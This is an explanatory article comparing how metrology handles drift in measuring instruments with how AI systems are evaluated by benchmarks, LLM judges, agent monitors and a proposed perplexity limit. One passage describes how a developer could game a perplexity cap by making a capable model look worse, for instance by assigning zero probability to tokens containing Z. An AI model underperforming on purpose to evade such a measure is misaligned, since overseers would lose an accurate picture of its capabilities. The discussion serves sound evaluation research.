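# Anchoring AI Monitoring to Fixed Reference Standards: What Metrology's Handling of Drift Offers and Where It Fails

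## How measuring instruments drift and how metrology handles it

Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists keep balances, thermometers, clocks and electrical meters consistent with one another and with agreed units, and much of their work is dealing with instruments that change as they age. People who test AI have recently become interested in their methods. Developers score AI systems using test questions, human ratings and other AI models, all of which can also change over time. If this year's score is lower than last year's, they have to work out whether the system got worse or the scoring got stricter. Laboratories have faced the same problem with physical instruments for well over a century and have established routines for handling it.

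### A balance that reads high

Suppose a laboratory owns an analytical balance that displays hundredths of a milligram and a nominally 100 g steel weight with a certified value of 100.00347 g. One January, a technician puts the weight on the balance ten times, and the readings average 100.00347 g. The weight then stays in its case for a year. When the same technician repeats the measurements in the same room at the same temperature, the average is 100.00352 g. The balance now reads 0.05 mg high.

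The official terms for these ideas come from the international vocabulary of metrology (VIM), which eight international bodies maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. The third edition (JCGM, 2012) defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". For the balance, that is the mass of the object on the pan. The word "intended" matters because the quantity someone wants can differ from the quantity the instrument actually measures. In one of the vocabulary's examples, an engineer wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but measures it in a room at 23 °C, so the result needs a correction however good the ruler is. Measuring can also disturb the object, as when a voltmeter draws noticeable current and lowers the voltage it displays.

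The extra 0.05 mg is drift. JCGM defines instrumental drift as a gradual or stepwise change in the indication (the number on the display) caused by changes in the instrument's own properties. A change in the object does not count. If the weight had picked up grease from someone's fingers, the higher reading would have been correct. The effect of a known disturbance, such as the temperature of the room, does not count either. Metrologists call such a disturbance an influence quantity. The technician therefore has to work under the same conditions a year apart, so that the effect of a warmer room isn't mistaken for ageing in the balance.

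The steel weight is the reference standard, an object with an assigned value and a stated uncertainty, with which the laboratory compares other things. JCGM reserves the term for a laboratory's best weight and uses "working standard" for the ones in daily use, but the wider sense is common. A calibration service assigned the value of 100.00347 g by comparing the weight with a better one, which a national institute had compared with a still better one. An unbroken, documented series of calibrations like this is called a traceability chain. Each link adds its own uncertainty, so the uncertainty grows on the way down to the laboratory bench. The chain has many links because of cost and time, according to *Measurement Process Characterization*, a chapter in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The reference laboratory cannot calibrate every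 weight in the country, so secondary and tertiary laboratories do most of the work.

As JCGM points out, traceability does not ensure that a result's uncertainty is small enough for the job or that nobody made a mistake. The value and uncertainty of a standard also have to hold at the moment of use, because a weight can change after a laboratory certifies it. Even the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram appears to have changed.

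### Calibration and adjustment

Calibration, as the VIM defines it, has two steps. The technician first puts objects of known value on the instrument and records what it displays, along with the uncertainties of the known values and the readings. The technician then uses that record to turn later readings into results. In the example, the first step yields a line on a certificate stating that at 100 g the balance reads 0.05 mg high, give or take 0.02 mg. The second step is subtraction, so when the balance displays 100.12345 g, the laboratory reports 100.12340 g. Neither step changes the balance's settings, although in everyday speech calibrating a balance means making it read correctly. JCGM notes that many people take the first step alone to be calibration.

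OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for legally regulated measurements, defines adjustment alongside calibration in its *International vocabulary of terms in legal metrology (VIML)* (2022). Adjustment is whatever a technician does to a measuring system so that it gives the prescribed readings for given values, such as resetting the zero of a balance or changing its gain. Calibration has to come first, because nobody can remove an error of unknown size, and the system usually needs calibrating again after the adjustment. Many balances have a button that performs an adjustment with a built-in weight. People often call this "self-calibration", a name that JCGM considers a mistake.

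The order matters for last year's results as much as for next year's. The reading before adjustment is the best evidence about every weighing of the past twelve months. A technician who presses the button first, and then notes that the balance reads correctly, has thrown that evidence away. Among the purposes of periodic calibration, ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007) include exactly this backward look: has the instrument altered in a way that casts doubt on the results delivered since last time? (ILAC is the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories.)

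Verification is a yes-or-no finding that an instrument meets a requirement, often that its error lies within a set limit called the maximum permissible error. Calibration in metrology involves comparing an instrument with a standard, but machine learning researchers use the word for the match between a model's stated confidence and how often the model is right.

### Checks between calibrations

If a balance shifts in March and the next calibration falls in January, ten months of weighings are wrong before anyone notices. Laboratories therefore weigh the same object repeatedly between calibrations. AASHTO re:source, an American programme that assesses laboratories testing road and building materials, teaches the practice with a 2,000 g mass. The laboratory places it on the balance each morning and takes five readings.

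An object used in this way is a check standard. It has to be stable, but its true value can remain unknown. A lump of brass of unknown mass would do, because the technician only checks whether today's reading agrees with earlier ones. It cannot show whether the balance was right to begin with. JCGM likewise allows reference materials without an assigned value to be used for controlling precision, but requires an assigned value for calibration.

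What should a laboratory conclude when the readings move to a new level and stay there? NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?* lists the possible causes:

- change or damage to the reference standards;
- change or damage to the check standard itself;
- a change of procedure that undermines the assumptions behind the measurement.

This list omits the balance, which makes sense for a laboratory that compares a customer's weight with its own, because a constant offset in the balance cancels out. Where staff read the value straight off the display, the balance is also a possible cause. In either case, the shift alone does not identify the cause, but a second check weight helps. If both weights read 0.05 mg high, the balance or the procedure has probably changed, and if only one does, that weight has probably changed. When the scatter of the readings changes but the average does not,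 NIST names loss of control over the environment, changed handling and badly worn equipment as possible causes.

Another weakness of a laboratory checking itself is that its staff know what the answer should be. For this reason, some of the methods NIST describes for finding bias involve other laboratories. In a measurement assurance program, a reference laboratory sends out an object and the client measures it as a blind sample. In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same standard in turn and compare their results.

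#### Two kinds of control chart

A control chart plots the check readings over time, with a center line at the usual value and a limit on either side. On a Shewhart chart, named after the American physicist Walter Shewhart, the technician judges each reading by itself and investigates if it falls outside the limits, which are commonly set three standard deviations from the center line. NIST recommends the chart because it is easy to set up and detects large changes well. It is slow to detect changes of about half to one standard deviation.

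Control limits catch large shifts in a balance much sooner than small ones. Suppose the morning readings of a check weight have a standard deviation of 0.03 mg and the limits are set at three standard deviations, or 0.09 mg, above and below the center. If the balance shifts by 0.12 mg overnight, the next reading has about an 84% chance of falling outside the limits. If it shifts by only 0.03 mg, each reading has about a 2% chance, and the laboratory will wait about 44 mornings on average for a signal. Narrower limits would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. With limits at two standard deviations, a stable balance would trigger one about every 22 mornings on average.

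The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA chart, gets around this by carrying the past along. Each morning the technician computes

z(today) = λ × (today's reading) + (1 − λ) × z(yesterday),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today's reading has a weight of 0.2, yesterday's 0.16, the day before's 0.128, and so on down. Random scatter largely cancels in such an average. Its standard deviation settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of single readings, here one third, or 0.01 mg, so the limits can move in to 0.03 mg. A lasting shift does not cancel. After a shift of 0.03 mg the average creeps up to the limit and a little scatter carries it over, after about eleven mornings on average instead of 44.

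The EWMA chart responds more slowly to a big jump. A shift of 0.12 mg moves the average by only 0.024 mg on the first morning, still inside the limit, and by a total of 0.043 mg by the second. The chart is also harder to set up, so NIST suggests it when the aim is to detect small changes quickly. A laboratory can draw both charts from the same readings.

The limits for either chart have to come from readings taken over many days. NIST warns that precise instruments often vary more from day to day than within a single session, because small changes in the surroundings and in handling are hard to control. Limits based on ten readings from one morning would be far too tight, and the chart would raise false alarms throughout the year.

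#### Why the check item has to resemble the workload

According to NIST, the check item must be stable, always available, and of the same type and geometry as the items the laboratory normally measures. One item is usually enough, and the laboratory can draw it at random from the workload or set a specific item aside.

A check standard needs to resemble the items being measured, or it can miss errors that affect them. Suppose a laboratory checks its balance with a steel weight but mostly weighs glass flasks. A flask displaces more air than a steel weight of the same mass, so a change in air pressure alters its apparent weight more. The flask can also pick up moisture or static charge. If any of these effects grows, the flask measurements will be wrong while the chart for the steel weight stays flat. The standard should also be similar in size to the items, because an instrument's response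 can depend on the value it is measuring. A steady reading at 100 g therefore gives little assurance about samples of 2 g.

Chemists meet the same problem when they check an analyzer with a manufactured sample instead of real blood. They want the sample to be commutable, meaning that two measuring procedures that agree on patients' samples should also agree on the manufactured one. Checks of this kind cannot detect some errors because those errors affect the check item and the items routinely measured alike. NIST gives the example of a constant source of heat near metal parts, which makes the length measurements wrong even if every instrument is properly calibrated and every control chart is in order. Generally, only people who know the technique thoroughly will notice such an error.

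### How long to wait before recalibrating

The calibration interval is the time or amount of use a laboratory allows between calibrations. If it is too long, instruments that are out of calibration stay in service, and the laboratory may have to recall its reports, as AASHTO re:source notes. If it is too short, the laboratory pays for unnecessary calibrations.

The international guidance on recalibration intervals is a joint document, ILAC-G24/OIML D 10, whose current edition replaced the 2007 one in 2022. OIML's *Revision of D 10* (2022) contains the result of the preliminary ballot on the final draft, 35 votes to none, and a note that the drafters added at Germany's request. The note lists calibration at set intervals as one means of maintaining traceability, alongside process control and intermediate checks. The Gulf states' standards body adopted the 2022 edition in October 2025 as GSO's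 *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2025), which covers manufacturers and inspection bodies as well as laboratories.

When a laboratory has no history from which to set an instrument's first calibration interval, ILAC and OIML say an experienced person should decide, considering factors such as the manufacturer's recommendation, how heavily the instrument will be used, its surroundings, the uncertainty required and published data on similar devices. AASHTO re:source describes the common shortcut of borrowing another laboratory's interval, which is safe only if that laboratory has similar procedures, usage, surroundings and tolerance for risk, and which doesn't show when the interval should change. For mass laboratories, NIST (2019) gives a more definite method, in which the first interval can be the time until a control chart shows its first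 reading beyond the warning limits with no apparent correctable cause, subject to recommended maximum limits.

The first calibration interval can be a guess, but ILAC and OIML advise against keeping it fixed without review. The 2007 edition of their guidance sets out five methods of review, and the comparison table in the 2022 draft still includes a Method 5.

The staircase method is the simplest. After each calibration, the laboratory lengthens the next interval if the error was within, for example, 80 percent of the maximum permissible error, and shortens it if the error was over the limit. With a permissible error of 0.10 mg, a balance that is 0.05 mg off might go from twelve months to fifteen. The method reacts quickly and takes little clerical work, but it puts every instrument on its own timetable, which makes the workload uneven. ILAC and OIML caution against extreme intervals, since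 one failure after a very long interval may mean withdrawing many certificates. The rule also uses only the latest error, so it would lengthen the interval three times in a row for a balance that read 0.02 mg high, then 0.05 mg, then 0.08 mg, even though the balance is drifting toward the limit.

The control chart method detects that trend. The laboratory plots the results of successive calibrations against time, works out the scatter and the drift, and calculates the calibration interval from them. If a balance gains a steady 0.05 mg a year and may not stray by more than 0.06 mg, the interval, ignoring scatter, is a little over fourteen months. The analysis may also help to explain the drift and show whether the manufacturer's specification is reasonable. However, the method takes effort because the laboratory needs to know a good deal about how the instrument varies before it can start,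 and ILAC and OIML call the method very difficult to apply to complex instruments.

Some instruments, such as thermocouples at extreme temperatures or length gauges that rub against metal, wear out more with use than with age. A laboratory can recalibrate these after a set number of hours of use, so calibration costs depend directly on use. The method fails for instruments that drift in storage and for passive standards such as resistors, which have no running time to count. It also requires timers, which cost money and which users may interfere with.

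With in-service checking, or "black box" testing, staff check a few critical parameters daily or more often, using portable equipment or a "black box" made for the purpose. The instrument goes back for a full calibration only when it fails a check. This suits complex instruments, and instruments far from any calibration laboratory, because they stay in service as long as they pass. Choosing the parameters is hard, because an instrument may be failing on one that the black box does not measure. ILAC and OIML also acknowledge that the black box itself may drift.

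The last method covers other statistical approaches. A laboratory with many identical instruments can pool their records and set one calibration interval for the whole group. The interval should meet a target for reliability, which is the chance that an item is still within its limits when the interval ends. The target depends on how much the instrument affects the final result. NIST sets it at 95 percent for components that contribute between 1 and 25 percent of a measurement's uncertainty, and 99 percent for those that contribute more.

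### An uncertainty budget for the balance

The laboratory now knows that its balance read 0.05 mg high in January, so it subtracts that amount from its readings. When it weighs a customer's sample in August, it uses an uncertainty budget to estimate how far off the result could be. The budget lists the sources of uncertainty, the size of each and their combined size.

| Source | What the laboratory knows | Standard uncertainty | Square (mg²) |
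|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Figure on the certificate | 0.02 mg | 0.0004 |
| Repeatability | Scatter of repeated readings | 0.03 mg | 0.0009 |
| Drift since January | Within ±0.06 mg, from past records | 0.06/√3 ≈ 0.035 mg | 0.0012 |
| Combined | Square root of the sum | 0.05 mg | 0.0025 |
| Expanded | Combined, times a coverage factor of 2 | 0.10 mg | |

The laboratory must express all the entries as standard deviations before adding them. For repeatability, it calculates the standard deviation from its own readings, which JCGM calls a Type A evaluation. Any other evaluation is Type B and can draw on certificates, published values, experience and information about drift, which JCGM explicitly mentions. Here, the laboratory knows from its records only that the balance has never moved by more than 0.06 mg between calibrations. It has no reason to favor any value within that range, so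 it treats them all as equally likely. The variance of a quantity spread evenly between −a and +a is a²/3, so the laboratory divides 0.06 mg by √3 to get the standard deviation.

Adding the squares is valid only if the sources of uncertainty are independent. If the same hot summer increases both the drift and the scatter, the laboratory also has to include the covariance between them. It then multiplies the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor to get a range likely to contain the true value. A factor of 2 gives about 95 percent coverage when the errors follow a bell curve, so the laboratory reports its sample as 100.12340 g ± 0.10 mg.

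A budget also shows where effort would reduce uncertainty most. Drift accounts for nearly half of the sum of squares. A certificate with no uncertainty would only bring the expanded uncertainty down from 0.10 mg to 0.09 mg, while recalibrating often enough to hold drift within ±0.03 mg would bring it to 0.08 mg. If the laboratory let the interval grow until drift could reach ±0.12 mg, the expanded uncertainty would rise to 0.16 mg. The whole calculation depends on the drift entry, which is a judgment from past behavior. That judgment doesn't cover sudden damage, such as someone dropping the balance, which is a reason to check it every morning.

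One component of measurement uncertainty, which JCGM calls definitional uncertainty, results from limited detail in the definition of the measurand, the quantity to be measured. If a customer asks for the mass of a powder without specifying how dry it should be, several answers are equally correct. No measurement of that mass can have an uncertainty smaller than the definitional uncertainty, however good the balance, and only a fuller definition can lower that minimum.

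Metrologists have not agreed on how to define uncertainty. Under the current definition, it is a number describing the spread of values that may be attributed to the measurand. A proposed replacement defined it as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about 450 people gave opinions on the proposal at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds were in favor, and half wanted more justification before deciding. The working group on vocabulary kept the current definition in its draft. The uncertainty budget for the balance is the same under both definitions.

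### From masses to ratings and labels

Mass is an easy case because differences and ratios of masses are meaningful, which isn't true of many useful scales. JCGM uses the term "ordinal quantities" for properties that can be ranked but not subtracted, such as abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five. A pain of four is worse than a pain of two, but we can't say it is twice as bad. Ratings of AI outputs from one to five are also ordinal, so averaging them assumes that the steps between ratings are equal.

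Labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" have no magnitude. The third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* calls them nominal properties and excludes them from measurement. It does allow counting, so the share of answers that pass a test is a quantity even though each pass is only a label. ISO/IEC's draft fourth edition (2026), which was out for a vote between April and July 2026, softens the exclusion by adding a chapter on the "examination" of nominal properties, with separate entries for standards, calibration, traceability and uncertainty. JCGM's working group on uncertainty also held a workshop on AI in November 2025. JCGM concluded, among other things, that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology and that uncertainty is relevant when an AI system classifies things.

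Most scoring of AI systems uses one of three instruments. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. A judge is a language model that scores an AI system's outputs, for example by rating its answers from one to five. An agent monitor is a program, often also a language model, that tracks an AI agent as it uses software tools to carry out a task, and flags actions that look harmful or out of line with the agent's instructions. Any of them may give a different result next year for identical behavior, for instance because a provider has replaced the model behind a judge. Much as the technician does with the check weight, evaluators can test a judge for such changes by having it rescore an anchor set, which is a fixed set of items that usually have human labels.

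## Proposals to treat AI evaluation as measurement

Researchers were comparing benchmarks to laboratory instruments before language models became common as judges. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019), a paper from Google, pointed out that in other sciences nobody reports a mass or a length without the instrument's precision and resolution. Precision is how closely repeated readings agree, and resolution is the smallest change the instrument can detect. AI researchers often compared two systems on a benchmark without checking whether the benchmark could detect the difference between them.

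### A word-similarity test as an instrument

Welty and colleagues examined WS353, a 2002 list of 353 word pairs that researchers use to test how well a program judges the similarity of words. Between 13 and 16 people rated each pair from 0 to 10, and the mean rating became the reference value. A program's score is the rank correlation between its similarity values and those means. The score is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

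Raters disagreed a lot, which the means don't show. "Precedent" and "antecedent" have a mean of 6.04, but individual ratings ran from 0 to 9.5. The standard deviation of a pair's ratings averaged 1.7 points. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only by chance, was 0.59, and linguists usually want at least 0.6. Averaging over more raters would make the means steadier, but only the control pair, "tiger" and "tiger", has a true value for its mean to approach. "King" and "cabbage", for example, got the lowest rating, although readers of Lewis Carroll will connect them. Welty and colleagues therefore studied how far the ratings agree with one another and with a repeat of the exercise, rather than how accurate they are.

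For the repeat, they gave the original instructions to 50 new raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and again collected 13 ratings per pair. The old and new means had a rank correlation of 0.87, and the average standard deviation rose from 1.7 to 2.06. The mean rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1994 and died in 2004. Many of the other pairs that changed most also contain names. The raters have drifted if the measurand of WS353 is a fixed similarity, but if it is how people see the words today, the new ratings are right and the old means are out of date. The new raters also came from a different pool, so time may not be the only cause of the changes.

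To find the resolution, Welty and colleagues showed raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar, or whether they were equally similar. The answers matched the original ratings 95 percent of the time only when the pairs' mean ratings differed by at least 1.8 points. About 46 percent of all possible comparisons fall below that threshold, so much of the ranking behind a system's score could be arbitrary.

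They then rescored four published systems using the original ratings and two re-runs.

| Ratings used | CLEAR+TSA | CLEAR | TSA | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.841 | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.739 |
| First re-run | 0.748 | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.643 |
| Second re-run | 0.670 | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.563 |

Welty and colleagues correlated each system with each original rater separately. The average correlations for the four systems lay between 0.50 and 0.56, with a standard deviation across raters of more than 0.1. No two systems differed significantly (p = 0.19 to 0.72), and they concluded that WS353 cannot distinguish the four systems.

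That is probably too strong. The test statistics fit a comparison of four separate groups of raters, but all four sets of correlations came from the same raters. A rater who answers erratically lowers every system's correlation, and a paired test would remove this shared noise. The systems also ranked in the same order all three times. The evidence that the scores themselves shifted is stronger. The best system scored 0.670 on the second re-run, lower than the worst system scored on the original ratings, so anyone comparing scores from different sets of raters could easily pick the wrong system.

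### A theory of measurement for AI

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) outlines a more ambitious programme that would combine metrology, psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits) and two branches of mathematical theory.

One of these is the representational theory of measurement, which sets out when numbers can stand for things. An evaluator starts with a relation such as "at least as capable as" and looks for a function f such that f(A) ≥ f(B) exactly when system A is at least as capable as system B. This works only if the relation is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. AI systems can easily break the rule. Suppose one system counts as more capable than another if it does better on at least two of three tasks, and the rankings are as follows:

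- coding: A, B, C;
- mathematics: B, C, A;
- translation: C, A, B.

When AI system A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no single capability score can represent the results. Perrier accepts that evaluators may need several dimensions, or an ordering that leaves some systems unranked.

Where a scale does exist, the theory also determines which arithmetic the scale allows. Leaderboard positions give only an order. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Its capability scores allow comparisons of differences, but their zero point is arbitrary. Training time and energy use have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one system uses twice as much energy as another. Perrier suggests that every claim to have measured something should state the objects, the number system, the rule connecting them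 and the changes of scale that would preserve its meaning. Anyone who averages one-to-five ratings would then have to justify doing so.

The other branch is measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability. Perrier would define anything observable about an AI system as a function from the system's possible states to numbers. In practice, anyone who wanted to measure "understanding" would first have to turn it into a repeatable procedure.

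Metrology and psychometrics would apply at different levels of a system. Perrier describes five levels: hardware, system software, the model, its behavior on tasks, and broader properties such as cooperation between agents or alignment with human values. Engineers can measure a chip's voltage or power consumption with instruments traceable to the International System of Units. No such instrument exists for alignment, so evaluators have to infer it from patterns of behavior, much as psychologists infer personality from questionnaire answers.

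Perrier also points out that a developer may retrain an AI system between tests, and outsiders may not be able to see what changed. This makes drift harder to detect, because repeated measurements reveal a change in the instrument only if the object stays the same. An anchor set avoids this problem when the instrument is a judge, because the stored answers do not change. There is no such remedy when the object is a hosted model that its provider keeps updating. Perrier's paper is an outline with no measurements, so it does not show whether a scale for capability or alignment would meet the theory's conditions.

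### What the metrology institutes have taken on

The US government's AI Action Plan assigned NIST to lead work on the science of measuring AI. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests leading models for capabilities and risks in areas such as cybersecurity. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman list some of the questions that CAISI considers open. They write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. For example, a developer may claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems.

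Several of their questions concern instruments that change or may be unreliable: how to validate a language model used as a judge, how to measure improvement over time when benchmark results conflict, and whether publishing a benchmark limits its usefulness for future tests. They also ask how to identify and report the sources of uncertainty in a score, a problem for which NIST has developed statistical models. None of the selected questions concerns reference standards, traceability or how often to recalibrate.

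NIST also runs the Metrology Center, a public catalogue of AI metrics and test methods. Anyone can submit an entry, and review is public. The entry for ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, has a short definition, a list of uses and a reference, but no figure for precision or resolution. NIST states that listing a method does not mean NIST has endorsed it, validated it or found it suitable.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's metrology institute, has published a position paper, *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The laboratory plans to offer on-demand tests of specific aspects of AI systems, along with a framework for judging data quality, starting with examples from medicine and manufacturing. It has taken part in European projects on heart recordings, mammography, wearable devices and pollen classification. In most of these, AI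 interprets readings from a physical instrument, so metrologists can trace at least the input to a reference standard, which they can't do when scoring a chatbot's answers.

The laboratory considers it unwise for metrology institutes to compete with large technology companies, and thinks that continuing checks on whether algorithms comply with requirements probably belong with regulators or specialist bodies. Most institutes also lack expertise in the social effects of AI. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), which two of the laboratory's staff helped write, argues that benchmarks capture a system's immediate output but miss what happens when people use it, a problem that more precise benchmarks would not fix.

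The institutes have begun to coordinate. In Duncan's *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, the National Physical Laboratory announced that it and its German and South Korean counterparts would present at a summit on AI standards in March 2025. JCGM held a workshop on AI that November. The National Physical Laboratory writes that institutes could supply standard data sets and quality-assured benchmarks, which would be a step toward reference standards. However, neither the Laboratory's plans nor NIST's catalogue includes a benchmark with a certified value or a comparison in which several laboratories score the same AI system.

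### Which parts have a counterpart

The table compares the balance from the previous section with AI evaluation as these proposals describe it. "Missing" means none of the proposals supplies that item.

| Metrology | For the balance | In AI evaluation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The balance | A benchmark, judge, agent monitor or panel of raters | Present, often without a stated precision or resolution |
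| Measurand | Mass of the object | Capability, safety or quality of an answer | Present, but often poorly defined |
| Reference standard | Certified steel weight | Human or expert labels, used as a substitute | Missing: a value with a stated uncertainty that an independent body maintains |
| Check standard | Weight read every morning | Anchor set, or a fixed text | Present |
| Traceability chain | Certificates leading to a national institute | Judge compared with labels, labels taken from raters | Missing above the hardware level |
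| Interlaboratory comparison | Laboratories measure one weight in turn | Laboratories score the same outputs | Missing |

The check standard carries over most easily, since a file of stored answers is more stable than any steel weight.

The reference standard is much harder to establish. Welty and colleagues compare the WS353 ratings to the original meter rod, which was used to calibrate other measures, but the values changed when they collected the ratings again. A calibration chain from a judge to human labels ends with the labelers' opinions, and people may disagree about what correct behavior is. A laboratory can still report how much its raters vary, as Welty and colleagues did, but it cannot report how far their ratings are from a true value.

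### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested a measure that needs neither raters nor a judge. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text of n tokens,

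log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's value for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, was about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If the company uses natural logarithms, the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

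*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects major new capabilities once models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on the same text, taken from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity, also called loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fixed text makes a good check standard as long as developers keep it out of the training data. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that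 splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published curve may not correct for this. If it does not, part of the curve reflects a change in the unit of measurement.

#### Comparing one laboratory with another

The tokenizer causes a bigger problem in comparisons between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the negative logarithms of their probabilities adding up to 100 for each. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the models average 1.00 and 0.80 per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's Claude models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's models, so they would appear closer to any fixed limit.

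This is easy to correct if both models read the same text. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* multiplies each model's log-perplexity by its own token count to get the total for the text, then divides each total by a common token count. In the example, 0.80 × 125 / 100 = 1.00. But the companies have not used the same text. Anthropic published its own curve in December, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared data set fairly easily. This data set would serve the same purpose as the weight that a reference laboratory sends around to its clients.

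#### What perplexity leaves out

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well, so Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. As Lorica (2026) sums up the reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, such a limit would also give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and time to find better ways to train models.

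OpenAI's models illustrate the first point. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models*, estimated the size of the effect using models anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose about 52 percent as fast as at the frontier (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). On that estimate, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by at most half. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap gave those companies a reason to put more effort into later training.

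*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that even as a measure of prediction, perplexity does not always rank the more accurate model higher, because it also depends on confidence. Suppose two models each choose between two tokens ten times. The first gives the right token a probability of 0.6 in nine cases and 0.001 in the tenth, so it is right nine times and has a log-perplexity of 1.15. The second gives the right token 0.6 in eight cases and 0.4 in the other two, so it is right only eight times but has a lower, and therefore better, log-perplexity of 0.59.

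Gaming is a familiar problem in legal metrology, where a shopkeeper may profit from a rigged scale. Under a perplexity limit, a developer would gain by making a model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but would have to examine the training data and methods closely to find subtler versions.

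Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit as one part of a wider agreement. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not cover advances outside pretraining, and he proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan has offered to work on shared measures. Neither of their companies has yet said which other measurements would capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

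## Experiments that replace the judge and keep the items fixed

Rescoring stored answers can show whether two judges differ, much as the steel weight shows whether a balance has drifted. A balance often drifts gradually, but a new model can change a judge all at once. Three studies published between July and October 2026 used this test on student essays, research proposals and pairs of chatbot answers.

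### Severity, and why correlation misses it

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, borrowed the methods exam boards use to compare human markers. Twelve language models from four providers scored 2,377 student essays, each at least three times. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored on five marks of up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 were in English.

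The judges differed most in severity, which is how far a judge's average score is below or above that of a reference group. On the Portuguese essays, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a span of 219 points. Yet for all twelve judges, the correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56.

Correlation doesn't measure a judge's severity, because subtracting the same number from all of a judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. If one judge gives three essays 700, 600 and 500 points and another gives them 500, 400 and 300, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. With a pass mark of 550, the first judge passes two essays and the second passes none. Evaluators who choose a judge by its correlation with human scores therefore can't tell from that correlation whether the judge is harsher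 or more lenient than the human scorers.

The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, with one set of marks per essay, so the zero point is uncertain. This doesn't affect the 219-point span, which is a difference between two judges. Two trained raters scored each English essay, so there the judges can be compared with people. The raters' averages differed by 1 percent of the score range or less, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent of it. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation across judges was still 8 to 15 times the value estimated from the human pairs.

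Part of a judge's severity comes from the prompt, so an evaluator who edits the prompt changes the instrument even if the model stays the same. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese scoring instructions, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to severe (a rank correlation of 0.89). In English, the order changed considerably (0.56). *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when the instructions were changed on purpose. Twelve models judged whether research proposals were methodologically sound. With a neutral prompt, they accepted on average 74 percent of the proposals that reviewers had rated poorly. When the prompt told them to reject anything not clearly strong, they accepted only 20 percent of those, but the share of good proposals they recognized fell from 92 to 36 percent.

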